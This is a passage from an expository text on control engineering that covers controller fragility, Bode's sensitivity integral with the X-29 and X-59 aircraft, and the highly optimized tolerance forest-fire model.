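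The example comes from the textbook by Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, in a chapter on controllers whose "sole purpose" is to maximize a stability margin. The ambiguity set contains the plant multiplied by any gain from 1 up to a chosen limit. Doyle and colleagues prove that the limit must be below 4 for this plant, and they arbitrarily pick 3.5 to illustrate the method. Keel and Bhattacharyya's version of the resulting controller tolerates gains up to 3.5 times nominal. But *Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) reports that it fails when the gain drops by 0.08 percent, to 0.9992 of nominal. Its phase margin, the extra shift in the wave that it can tolerate, is 0.17 degrees.

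### Why the upper margin uses up the lower one

A *Nyquist diagram* shows where the two limits come from. It plots the loop response L as a curve in the complex plane, with one point for every positive and negative frequency. The loop is stable if the curve circles the point −1 counterclockwise once for each unstable pole in the plant and the controller. Here the plant and the controller each have one unstable pole, so the curve must circle −1 twice.

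Multiplying the gain by m stretches the curve away from the origin by a factor of m. For a corrected version of the controller, discussed below, the curve starts at −0.285 for a constant signal, crosses the real axis again at about −1.0036 for a wave of 14 radians per second, and then returns to the origin. The point −1 has to stay between these two crossings. Raising the gain by a factor of 1/0.285, or 3.5, moves the right-hand crossing to −1, while lowering it to just 1/1.0036, or 0.9965, of its original value moves the left-hand crossing there.

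To raise the upper limit, a designer has to move the right-hand crossing closer to the origin. Moreira and Basilio point out that this shifts the diagram to the right and so reduces the lower margin. Because scaling the controller scales both crossings, the textbook's theorem implies that the ratio of the highest to the lowest tolerable gain must be below 4 for every controller of this plant. If the upper limit is 3.5, the lower limit must therefore be above 0.875. The actual design's lower limit was even closer to 1, because the specification required nothing at gains below 1.

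The designer had put the nominal plant at the edge of the ambiguity set. The guarantee held for every plant in the set, but the controller failed just outside it.

The set in this example is off-centre and leaves out changes in phase, and recentring it fixes only the first fault. If the corrected controller is made 1.87 times stronger, the loop tolerates gains from about 0.53 to 1.88. But a phase shift of less than 3 degrees still destabilizes it, because the curve runs very close to the real axis between the two crossings. A set that contains only changes in gain does not account for this sensitivity.

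### Mäkilä's objections

The debate in the journal was short and unfriendly. *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) contains four objections by P. M. Mäkilä, a control theorist in Finland, and a reply by Keel and Bhattacharyya. Mäkilä argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poor, that changing the optimization criterion would easily fix the problem, and that changing the implementation would also fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all four objections.

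The complaint about the examples is partly fair. The textbook describes idealized design problems of this kind as mainly pedagogical, and no engineer would choose a controller by its upper gain margin alone. But a simplified problem makes it easy to see how an optimizer treats a requirement that the designer forgot to state.

According to Moreira and Basilio, Mäkilä's *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999) found that the first controller was wrong because Keel and Bhattacharyya had used an inaccurate version of Q, an intermediate function in the calculation. The error seems to come from rounding. The textbook prints Q to four decimal places, which leaves one of its coefficients as 0.0003, and putting the printed Q into the final formula reproduces their controller's coefficients exactly. The correct controller is third order rather than sixth, but it still fails when the gain falls to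 0.9965 of nominal, a loss of 0.35 percent. That is about four times the loss the first controller tolerated, but still too small to be useful in practice.

Implementation can introduce a different kind of fragility. A computer can run the same controller in several ways, some of which magnify small errors. Suppose three of a controller's roots lie at −1, so its polynomial contains (s + 1)³, or s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1. If the computer stores the expanded coefficients and the last one becomes 1.001, an error of 0.1 percent, one root moves to −1.1 and the other two move just as far. If it instead stores three separate factors s + 1, an error of 0.1 percent in one of them moves one root by 0.1 percent. In *Fragility and robustness*, Paattilammi and Mäkilä (1999) studied the control of a paper machine's headbox and advised against the first arrangement, known as companion form, even when the design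 method is good.

Changing the arithmetic cannot fix the first example, though, because its gain margin belongs to the loop as a whole. An actuator that is half a percent too weak destabilizes the corrected loop however precisely the computer stores the coefficients. Most of the fragility in this example is simply the poor gain margin. If every numerator coefficient falls by 0.04 percent and every denominator coefficient rises by 0.04 percent, the controller's gain falls by 0.08 percent, which is enough to destabilize the original version. Keel and Bhattacharyya wrote that the fragility usually shows up as extremely poor gain and phase margins. Checking the gain margin would have caught it here, but Paattilammi and Mäkilä warn that several standard rules of thumb can miss fragility in other designs.

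### A measure that was far too pessimistic

Some of the most alarming numbers in the 1997 paper came from how Keel and Bhattacharyya measured fragility. They treated the controller's coefficients as the coordinates of a point. They found the distance from that point to the nearest one that makes the loop unstable, divided it by the controller's distance from the origin, and read the result as the percentage by which every coefficient could safely change.

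That reading fails when the coefficients differ greatly in size. In the fourth example, a μ design for an electromagnetic suspension, they range from about 1,500 to about 8 × 10¹⁷, and the measure gives a tolerance of roughly 10⁻¹³ percent. Moreira and Basilio worked out which change this figure corresponds to. It cuts the smallest coefficient by 80 percent and barely alters the others. That change is tiny only relative to the largest coefficient, which is hundreds of trillions of times larger than the smallest.

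Moreira and Basilio replaced the measure with one in which every coefficient can vary by the same percentage, and looked for the smallest percentage that can destabilize the loop. They computed it in two ways, which must agree because both give exact conditions for stability.

| Example | Tolerance by the 1997 measure | Tolerance per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as published | 0.00002% | 0.038% |
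| 1, corrected | 0.00009% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 1.16% | 4.34% |
| 4, magnetic suspension | about 10⁻¹³% | 6.58% |
| 6 | 0.0004% | 0.98% |

Under the new measure, the fourth example no longer looks alarmingly fragile. The first improves by a factor of about 1,800 but remains fragile. The measure therefore distinguishes the real problem in the first example from the artefact in the fourth.

An earlier hardware test supported the same conclusion. Marques (1999), in *The robustness of H-infinity control*, designed an H-infinity controller for a simple robot arm. The 1997 measure predicted that the controller would be fragile, but the predicted failure required changes of far more than 1,000 percent in the leading coefficients. The controller worked in practice and still stabilized the arm after its coefficients were perturbed by 200 percent. Because the test covered only one controller on one machine,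 it refutes the measure more clearly than it supports Marques's general conclusion that H-infinity methods give rather robust controllers.

### The same plant with a better criterion

Moreira and Basilio also redesigned the controller for the first plant. They minimized the peak of S, another H-infinity problem, instead of maximizing the upper gain margin. The reciprocal of that peak is the shortest distance between the Nyquist curve and −1, so lowering the peak helps protect against simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

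No controller for this plant can bring the peak of S below 3. S has to be 0 at the unstable pole, s = 2, and 1 at the unstable zero, s = 1, and any stable function with those two values has a peak of at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1). Even the best possible curve therefore passes within 1/3 of −1. If it crosses the real axis at −4/3 and −2/3, the loop tolerates gains from 0.75 to 1.5. Moreira and Basilio's controller nearly achieves this, tolerating gains from 0.751 to 1.498, with a phase margin of about 19 degrees. Each of its coefficients can vary by 14.2 percent, about 100 times the tolerance of the corrected original, but it lacks the original's large upper gain margin.

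They made a similar repair to the third example, which minimizes the peak of T multiplied by a weight. Changing one number in the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the coefficient tolerance from 4.34 to 7.69 percent but slightly lowered the upper gain limit.

So Mäkilä was right about the criterion, at least for these examples. H-infinity optimization produced both the fragile controller and its replacement, and the two differed because the designers chose different quantities to minimize. The answer to Keel and Bhattacharyya's title question is that a controller can be robust, fragile and optimal at once if "robust" refers to the wrong set. They gave a tutorial on the subject nearly twenty years later, *Robustness and fragility of high order controllers* (2016).

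### Who checks the criterion?

The answer leaves the designer with the job of knowing which criterion is the right one, and the redesigned controller shows how hard that is. Consider controllers of the form k(s + 1)/(s − a) for the same plant. The closed loop then has the polynomial

$$s^2 + (k-a-2)\,s + (2a-k)$$

apart from a stable factor, and it is stable when k lies between a + 2 and 2a. The ratio of the two limits is 2a/(a + 2), which rises towards 2 as a increases. A designer who minimizes the peak of S, and nothing else, therefore has a reason to make a as large as possible. In Moreira and Basilio's controller a is 3,023 and k is about 4,027.

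Moreira and Basilio compare it with two slower controllers. Keel and Bhattacharyya had picked one arbitrarily, to show that it was less fragile than the "optimal" design. Moreira and Basilio obtained the other by minimizing the peak of KS, the response of the control signal to sensor noise, with a = 7 and k = 12. The last column below is not in their comparison but follows from their formulas if time is in seconds.

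| Controller | Stable gain range | Phase margin | Tolerance per coefficient | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain increase (corrected) | 0.9965–3.5 | 0.4° | 0.14% | 0.4 ms |
| Arbitrary choice | 0.79–1.25 | 9.9° | 11.2% | 90 ms |
| Smallest peak of KS | 0.75–1.17 | 10.2° | 7.7% | 88 ms |
| Smallest peak of S | 0.75–1.50 | 19.2° | 14.2% | 0.3 ms |

Moreira and Basilio call the last controller less fragile than the arbitrary one "on all counts", which is true of the measures they used. But the peak of S doesn't measure delay tolerance or noise amplification. The last controller tolerates only about 1/300 of the delay, even less than the controller it was meant to improve on. It also amplifies fast sensor noise about 4,000 times on the way to the actuator, compared with 12 times for the KS design.

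Moreira and Basilio say that a practical design must also consider noise, disturbances and limits on the control signal, and they recommend criteria that combine several of these. This is good advice, and experienced engineers follow it, but it relies on somebody remembering each item. *Robust control tools*, a set of notes from Stanford, gives the standard view that a controller is badly designed if it cannot tolerate the variations it will meet in operation. This seems right, but it only helps a designer who knows what those variations will be.

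### Designing for errors in the controller

Whatever the faults of its examples, the 1997 paper started a line of research on *non-fragile* controllers, which are designed with controller errors included in the ambiguity set. *Robust, non-fragile and optimal controller design via linear matrix inequalities* (Abdallah, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 1998) allowed both the plant and the controller's gains to vary. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers have since restricted the controller's structure, chosen designs whose closed-loop roots move little, or addressed limited word length.

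Li and colleagues study controllers that engineers compute from recorded data without first identifying a model. The data are noisy, so many different plants could have produced them, and a cautious designer looks for a gain that stabilizes them all. A gain that stabilizes a single plant always tolerates some error, but one that stabilizes infinitely many plants may tolerate none, because the tolerances of the individual plants can shrink towards zero. Li and colleagues call a gain extremely fragile if it stabilizes every plant consistent with the data but an arbitrarily small error in it can destabilize some of them. They give exact conditions for this fragility and a method for finding a less fragile gain.

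## Unstable aircraft and the limit set by Bode's integral

A designer can repair many fragile controllers by choosing a better criterion, but no criterion removes the limit on feedback that Hendrik Bode published in 1945. This limit fixes the total amplification and suppression in a loop, summed over all frequencies, and the designer can choose only which frequencies are amplified.

### The integral and its conditions

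For a linear loop that is stable once closed, *Bode's sensitivity integral* is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i)$$

where the p's are the unstable poles of L, including any in the controller. If there are none, the integral is zero. The logarithm counts halving a disturbance at one frequency as exactly offsetting doubling it at another. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, state the condition on L: it must have at least two more poles than zeros, so that it falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

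Åström and Murray's loop, 3/(s + 1)³, meets this condition and has no unstable poles. Its S is below 1 at frequencies under about 0.91 radians per second and above 1 at higher frequencies. On a plot of ln|S| against frequency, the areas below and above the zero line are both about 0.82. If a designer changes the controller to suppress slow disturbances more, the area below the line grows, and the area above it has to grow by the same amount. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another.

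The proof integrates ln S around the boundary of a large half-disc in the right half of the complex plane. If L has no unstable poles and the closed loop is stable, ln S has no singularities there, so the integral is zero. The straight edge of the half-disc lies along the imaginary axis and gives Bode's integral. On the curved edge ln S is close to −L, so if L falls as 1/s², that edge's contribution vanishes as the half-disc grows, and Bode's integral must be zero. An unstable pole p of L makes S zero at s = p, where its logarithm is infinite. Dividing S by (s − p)/(s + p) removes the zero without changing the size of S at any real frequency. But far from the origin the logarithm of the new function is close to 2p/s, so the curved edge contributes enough to make Bode's integral πp.

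If L falls only as K/s, the curved edge adds −πK/2, and a loop can suppress more than it amplifies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², for which the integral is −π/2. The plant 1/(s − 1) under a constant gain of 10 is more extreme, because its S is below 1 at every frequency. This is the LQR guarantee again, and it requires an actuator that responds instantly. Any lag in the actuator adds a pole to L, and the integral returns to π.

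Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, deliberately uses the slow case. The controller suppresses a nearly periodic disturbance and its harmonics with time delays, and with suitable settings it does not amplify disturbances at the frequencies in between. However, it inverts a model of the plant, so the benefit should extend only to frequencies where the model is accurate.

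### Where the amplification goes

Many control engineers learned the integral from *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture by Gunter Stein of Honeywell. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not remove it. He likens modern synthesis methods such as LQG and H-infinity to digging machines that the designer steers from a distance, without necessarily looking at where the dirt lands.

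A controller can reduce the peak amplification by spreading the area required by Bode's integral over a wider band of frequencies. Suppose that a controller for a stable plant cuts all disturbances below 1 radian per second to a tenth of their size, which removes an area of ln 10, or about 2.3. If it spreads the matching increase evenly from 1 to 3 radians per second, it amplifies disturbances in that band by a factor of 3.2. If it spreads the increase from 1 to 101 radians per second, the factor is 1.02, which hardly matters.

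Some theorists therefore argued that the integral was no real restriction. Stein replied that a layer that thin requires L to follow a near-perfect circle around −1 over the whole range, so the loop must behave almost exactly as designed at frequencies far above those it was meant to control. Real loops don't, because structures bend, actuators lag and computers take samples. The *available bandwidth*, Ω, is Stein's term for the highest frequency at which the loop still follows its design. Relative errors in the plant model are well under 1 below Ω, but above it the designer can count only on L becoming small. So a designer who knows the plant poorly at high frequencies has to fit the amplification into a narrower band, which makes the amplification larger.

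A lower limit on the peak follows in two steps. Above Ω, L is small and ln|S| is close to zero, so nearly all of the integral has to come from frequencies below Ω. With one unstable pole p, the average of ln|S| over that band is then about πp/Ω, and the peak can't be below the average:

$$\max_\omega |S(i\omega)| \;\gtrsim\; e^{\pi p/\Omega}.$$

A loop that reached this limit would amplify every frequency in the band equally and suppress nothing. To be useful, it has to make S small at low frequencies. Stein lets S rise in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the range in which the loop is supposed to perform well, and then stay flat up to Ω. The rising part takes away a further area of Ω₁, and the flat part has to make up for it, which gives

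$$M = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega}\right).$$

*Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) describes a recent failure of this kind. The controllers were designed from linear models of increasing detail to suppress the vortices that a flow sheds behind an obstacle. Those based on the more detailed models were designed to suppress more of the flow's high-frequency modes, which pushed S above 1 over wide ranges of other frequencies. The real flow is nonlinear and can have secondary instabilities in those ranges. The controllers amplified these instabilities, so the attempt to suppress more modes made the loop unstable.

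### The X-29

Grumman's X-29 was a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, flown from 1984. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Designers accept this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downward, which wastes lift. They wanted the X-29 to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. But lift acts further forward at subsonic speeds, where the aircraft's unstable pole reached 6 radians per second, so a small pitching motion would double in about 0.12 seconds if uncorrected. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

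Stein estimated the available bandwidth, Ω, from the limits of the hardware. The sensors worked up to at least 120 radians per second, the aerodynamics to about 100 and the actuators to about 70. The computers, which sampled 80 times a second, passed signals well only up to 30 or 40, and a fuselage of that size starts to bend at about 40. Stein therefore set Ω at 40 radians per second.

With p = 6 and Ω = 40, S must peak at 1.6 or more even if the controller suppresses nothing. With Ω₁ = 3, the formula gives a peak of about 1.73, and Stein reports roughly 1.75. That peak guarantees a phase margin of only about 33 degrees. Stein worked out a realizable loop with nearly the ideal shape, and its phase margin was 35 degrees. The military specification was a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two.

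Several teams had worked on the controller with the synthesis tools of the time, and they realized only late that the aircraft was almost too unstable for its hardware to control. Stein recalled years of heated argument over what one team or another was doing wrong, which a short calculation with the integral could have prevented. The X-29 was given special permission to fly without meeting the specification, and margins measured in flight closely matched Stein's idealized loop. The aircraft completed 374 test flights without incident before it was retired in 1992. Stein's rule of thumb from the experience is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, whereas the X-29's was less than seven times.

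This calculation holds only for small movements. A control surface can move only so fast, so the available bandwidth shrinks when the command is large. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, the response to small commands overshot by about 100 percent. Larger commands drove the actuators to their speed limit, and commands slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. The Swedish JAS-39 Gripen, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in February 1989 after oscillations that involved this limit. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993 before a further redesign solved the problem.

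Stein saw the same problem at Chernobyl. By his estimate, the reactor's unstable pole was at only 1.5 to 2 radians per second, but the control rods moved too slowly even for that. The operators had also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that would have been the fallback.

### NASA's check and the X-59

In the 2025 NASA paper *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer repeated the X-29 analysis with detailed linear models. The results agreed closely with Bode's integral. For one flight condition with a pole at 3.0517, Grauer computed the integral for a basic loop, then with sensor and filter lags, then with an added compensator. The shape of S changed each time, but the area remained 3.0517π to every decimal place shown.

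Grauer also confirmed the value of 40 radians per second for the available bandwidth, but not Stein's reasons for it. The X-29's structure began to bend only at about 70 radians per second, and its computers were fast enough. The main restriction was an actuator lag at about 20 radians per second. This lag alone would have limited the bandwidth to about 25, but *lead compensation*, a filter that advances the signal's phase, raised it to 40. The available bandwidth, and therefore the bound, seems to depend partly on the controller, although Stein had described this bandwidth as a hardware property that no controller could change.

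A peak of S below about 1.31 guarantees the required phase margin of 45 degrees, but loops with higher peaks may also meet the requirement. One of Grauer's X-29 models has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of 45.0 degrees, though at a flight condition where the pole is only 2.9. At Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, where the pole is 5.1, the normal control mode has a peak of 2.7 and a phase margin of 35 degrees.

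The X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin developed to fly supersonically with a quieter boom, is about half as unstable as the X-29, with its most unstable pole at about 3.1 radians per second. But its long structure starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's figure, so its controller is about as constrained as the X-29's. The low bending frequency also rules out the simple use of lead compensation that helped the X-29. As the models improved before flight, the generic military requirements proved hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope, so NASA engineers worked out lower ones suited to this aircraft and its mission.

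Stein's formula did not predict the X-59's robustness well. The aircraft uses the same actuator as the X-29, which suggests an available bandwidth of about 25 and peaks between 1.5 and 2.2 at the worst pole. The detailed models showed higher peaks, up to about 2.5 in places. Yet the gain and phase margins were acceptable when Grauer checked them directly at 203 flight conditions. Grauer concludes that the integral helps explain why such aircraft are hard to control but is too imprecise to design with.

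The X-59 first flew supersonic on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). That is close to the design point in Grauer's analysis.

### Balancing a stick

Delay limits T much as Bode's integral limits S. In Leong and Doyle's stick-balancing bound, a delay τ and an unstable pole p force T to peak at e^(τp) or higher. L is infinite at p, so T = L/(1 + L) equals 1 there whatever the controller does. The delay contributes a factor e^(−τs) to T, which equals e^(−τp) at p, so the rest of T must equal e^(τp) there. The rest of T has no singularities in the right half-plane, so its size at p can't exceed its peak on the imaginary axis, which represents real frequencies. The delay factor has size 1 on that axis, so T has the same peak, which must be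 at least e^(τp).

For the stick,

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{(M+m)\,g}{M\,l}}$$

where M is the mass of the arm (3.25 kilograms), m that of the stick (0.1 kilograms), g the acceleration of gravity and l the effective length, two-thirds of the real one. For an effective length of one metre, p is 3.18 per second, so with a delay of 0.3 seconds τp is 0.95, which gives the earlier bound of 2.6. Cutting the length to a quarter doubles p and so squares the bound.

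These figures apply if the person looks at the point a distance l up the stick, or higher. If they look lower, at a height l₀, the stick can swing at a speed that leaves the point they are watching still. This adds an unstable zero at q = √(g/(l − l₀)) and multiplies the bound by (q + p)/|q − p|.

| Effective length | Height of gaze | Delay | Smallest possible peak of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.2 s | 1.9 |
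| 1 m | 1 m | 0.3 s | 2.6 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 s | 16 |
| 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.2 s | 3.6 |
| 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.3 s | 6.7 |

Balancing a long stick while looking halfway up it is much harder than balancing a short one, especially for someone wearing a cap that hides the stick's upper end. Leong and Doyle call their model grossly oversimplified, but the direction of its predictions matches experience. Reacting faster or looking higher helps, but spreading the amplification over a wide band doesn't, because the corresponding integral for T gives little weight to high frequencies.

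### Is fragility conserved?

Bode's integral allows a system to become less fragile overall, despite the phrase "conservation of fragility". For a linear loop with given unstable poles, the integral fixes the area under ln|S|, but the harm depends on how high the amplification is and which disturbances occur at those frequencies. Better hardware lowers the peak. If the X-29 had had an available bandwidth of 80 instead of 40, Stein's formula would have given a peak of about 1.31 instead of 1.73. Moving an aircraft's centre of gravity forward makes it less unstable, which reduces the area. In cells, chemical buffers can absorb part of a disturbance, and *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) proves that faster buffering makes Bode's integral smaller.

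Nonlinear controllers also fall outside the theorem. In *Beyond the Waterbed Effect*, Chen, Saikumar and colleagues (2018) tested one that resets part of its memory when a specified condition is met. On a stage that positions objects to within nanometres, it tracked commands better and let through less noise than a linear controller with a similar phase margin. But *Band-Passing Nonlinearity in Reset Elements* (2020) warns that resets create new signals at higher frequencies, which can reduce performance. Researchers have used information theory to extend a form of Bode's result to some noisy nonlinear systems, as in *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015). This extension needs its own assumptions and doesn't cover nonlinear systems in general.

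In biology, some uses of the idea are theorems about models. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* applies Bode's integral to a model of how a body regulates its number of cells. Stronger feedback suppresses slow fluctuations better but amplifies those at middle frequencies, which the paper calls "conservation of robustness". The result is exact for the linear model, but it holds for real cells only to the extent that the model describes them accurately.

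*Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proves that a linear network's fragility limits how strongly it can respond to outside signals. A network is fragile in this sense if a small change in the strength of its connections can make it unstable. A very responsive network of a given size and number of inputs must therefore be fragile, provided its connections are not too asymmetric. This result is an inequality, not a conservation law, so a badly designed network can be both fragile and unresponsive.

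Science News reported a "law of conservation of fragility" from the systems biologist Hans Westerhoff, under which strengthening one part of a biological network weakens another. This law concerns fragility across the parts of a network, whereas Bode's integral concerns amplification across frequencies, so proving one does not prove the other.

Other uses are analogies. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* describes how feedback in growing tissue moves fragility from one set of parameters to another, ideally a more reliable one. That is sensible engineering advice, but no integral fixes the total amount of fragility. In lecture slides, Doyle (2006) lists Bode with Carnot, Shannon and Turing as sources of hard limits, which are theorems. He also states that interesting systems are robust yet fragile, but this general claim is not a theorem.

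Conservation is also only an analogy when applied to a decision-maker that hedges over a set of possible worlds, because no known law relates its payoffs in those worlds to its payoff in a world it left out. Stein's warning about digging machines applies more directly. An optimizer puts the unavoidable amplification wherever its model predicts the least harm, but the model is usually least accurate at high frequencies, where there seems to be plenty of room for amplification.

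## A model forest optimized against known sparks

Under Bode's integral, a designer can move unwanted amplification but not remove it. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) deals with a different limit, a shortage of protection. A designer who cannot protect everything will protect the places where trouble is likely and leave the rest exposed. Jean Carlson and John Doyle illustrated the theory with an imaginary forest, simple enough that a reader can work out on paper the damage a wrong forecast causes.

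### The forest

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds one tree or is empty. A single spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty site, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads up, down and sideways to neighbouring trees until the whole connected patch has burned. The *yield* is the average share of the 1,024 sites that still hold a tree afterwards. Empty sites lower the yield because nothing grows on them, but an unbroken line of them forms a *firebreak*, which confines a fire to one patch.

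The designer knows how likely a spark is at each site, though not where the next one will land. In the main example the probability is

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j), \qquad P(x) \propto 2^{-[(m_x + x/N)/\sigma_x]^2}$$

where N is 32, m and σ are 1 and 0.4 for the first coordinate, and 0.5 and 0.2 for the second. Each factor is the tail of a bell curve. Most sparks land near the upper left corner, and the probability falls by a factor of about 10²⁰ between there and the opposite corner. Carlson and Doyle picked the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, mainly to avoid symmetrical layouts.

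A forester with no design might plant each site at random with the same probability. In a sparse random forest, the connected patches of trees are small and fires do little damage. On a very large grid, once trees cover about 59 percent of the sites, one connected patch stretches across the whole forest, and a single spark can burn a large part of it. Physicists call this density the *critical point*. A random forest has its highest yield there, because planting beyond that density increases fire losses by more than the number of trees added.

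Carlson and Doyle's designer does better by planting one tree at a time. Starting from an empty grid, a computer calculates the expected yield with a tree at each empty site in turn, then plants one where the yield would be highest. Filling the whole grid this way takes about 525,000 trials, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible forests. The yield keeps rising as the density passes the critical point, and it peaks above 0.9. After that, the remaining sites are worth more as firebreaks, so further planting reduces the yield.

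The best forest consists of compact patches with firebreaks around them. The patches are small in the dangerous corner and large where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle list four features of such systems:

1. They have high yields and tolerate the uncertainty they were designed for.
2. They are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.
3. Their structure is specialized and would almost never arise by chance.
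4. The sizes of their failures follow a power law.

In a *power law*, the probability of an event of size s or larger is proportional to s raised to a fixed negative power. Large events are rarer than small ones, but far more common than in a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential of the four features, although it attracted much of the attention.

### Self-organized criticality

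Physicists already had a popular explanation for power laws, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld had proposed in 1987. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) describes its standard model, a sandpile on a grid. Grains fall one at a time on random squares. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Grains leave only at the edges. The pile settles into a state in which one more grain may do nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid, and avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law. This is called *self-organized criticality* (SOC) because the pile reaches its critical point without anyone tuning it.

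In the forest version of SOC, trees sprout on random empty sites and occasional lightning burns whole patches. The tree density settles at about 0.4. The patches are ragged and look similar at every scale, whereas HOT patches are compact and their layout depends on where sparks tend to land.

The two forests also react differently to change. In a random forest, every part is statistically like every other, so it doesn't matter where the sparks land, and one extra tree hardly affects the distribution of fires. A HOT forest yields far more and has much smaller fires on average, but only while the sparks and firebreaks match the designer's assumptions. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle (1999) also added design to a sandpile model and found the same combination of high performance and high sensitivity.

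### How large each patch should be

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves the forest model with a short calculation. It treats the forest as a continuous area of size 1 instead of a grid. Let p be the density of sparks at a point and s the area of the patch around it. A spark there burns the whole patch, so the expected loss to fire is the integral of ps over the forest.

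Smaller patches need more firebreak. A square patch has sides of length √s and shares each of its four sides with a neighbour, so the length of firebreak per unit of forest is 2/√s. If a is the yield lost for each unit of length, and g a constant near 1 that allows for other shapes, the yield is

$$Y = 1 - \int p\,s\;d^2r - 2ag\int s^{-1/2}\,d^2r.$$

At the best patch size, a slightly larger patch would add as much fire loss as it saves in firebreaks. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

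$$p = ag\,s^{-3/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \left(\frac{ag}{p}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Patch size is therefore proportional to spark density to the power −2/3, so a place with eight times the sparks gets patches a quarter of the size. In this solution, the designer gives up exactly twice as much yield to firebreaks as to expected fires everywhere in the forest.

The power law follows if the sparks have a two-dimensional bell-curve distribution. The share of sparks that land outside any contour line of that distribution is proportional to the spark density on the line. Patches outside the line are larger than those on it, so the probability of a fire of size s or more is proportional to the spark density where patches have size s. That density is proportional to s to the power −3/2, so fires of size 100s or more are 1,000 times rarer than fires of size s or more.

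The optimizer produces the power law by allowing larger losses where sparks are less likely. The spark distribution does not follow a power law. Other spark distributions with exponential tails give the same exponent with small corrections, and simulations by Newman and colleagues on a 128-by-128 grid matched that exponent. Carlson and Doyle's earlier simulations had suggested an exponent closer to −1, perhaps because they produced too little data.

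### When the sparks move

The patch formula also makes it possible to calculate the price of a wrong forecast. Suppose a forest has two equal halves, and the designer expects 999 of every 1,000 sparks in the first. The spark densities differ by a factor of 999, and 999 to the power 2/3 is almost exactly 100. Patches in the second half should therefore be 100 times as large as those in the first. If the small patches have an area of 1 unit, the expected loss is

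$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 \approx 1.1.$$

If the sparks instead divide evenly between the halves, half of them burn 1 unit each and half burn 100. The expected loss is then 50.5 units, about 46 times as much as before, even though the number of sparks has not changed and every firebreak still works.

A designer who distrusts the forecast could hedge. The table compares three layouts with the same total length of firebreak. The columns give the share of sparks that actually land in the first half.

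| Patch sizes in the two halves | 99.9% | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 99.9 |
| 1.2 and 26 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| 3.3 and 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The second layout is the minimax choice for a designer who thinks the share could be anywhere from 99 to 99.9 percent. It loses about 0.15 units more than the first layout if the original forecast is right, but about a quarter as much at an even split, which is far outside the range the designer considered. So hedging over a narrow ambiguity set can also help outside the set.

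How much this helps depends on the direction in which the set extends. A designer who hedges over shares from 99.9 to 99.99 percent gains no protection against an even split, because the worst case in that range is 99.9 percent and the minimax choice is still the first layout. If any split is possible, the minimax choice is the third layout, the only one with the same loss in every column. But it triples the loss if the forecast is right.

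Carlson and Doyle describe a harsher change, in which sparks fall uniformly on a forest designed for a bell-curve distribution of sparks. The designer made the largest patches large because sparks were unlikely there. Those patches now catch the most sparks, so the probability of a fire rises in proportion to its size.

A gap in a firebreak can do similar damage even if the sparks don't change. One tree growing in the barrier between a small patch and a large one joins them into a single patch. In the two-part forest, a spark that would have burned 1 unit can then burn 101, and nearly all the sparks land in the small patches. Random forests have no such critical sites. Carlson and Doyle note that a designer can prepare for gaps or for several sparks at once, though this lowers the yield somewhat. Engineers often stay below the peak. In the forest this means planting fewer trees, so that many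 trees in the dangerous corner stand alone in a checkerboard pattern.

### A forest that ignores the forecast

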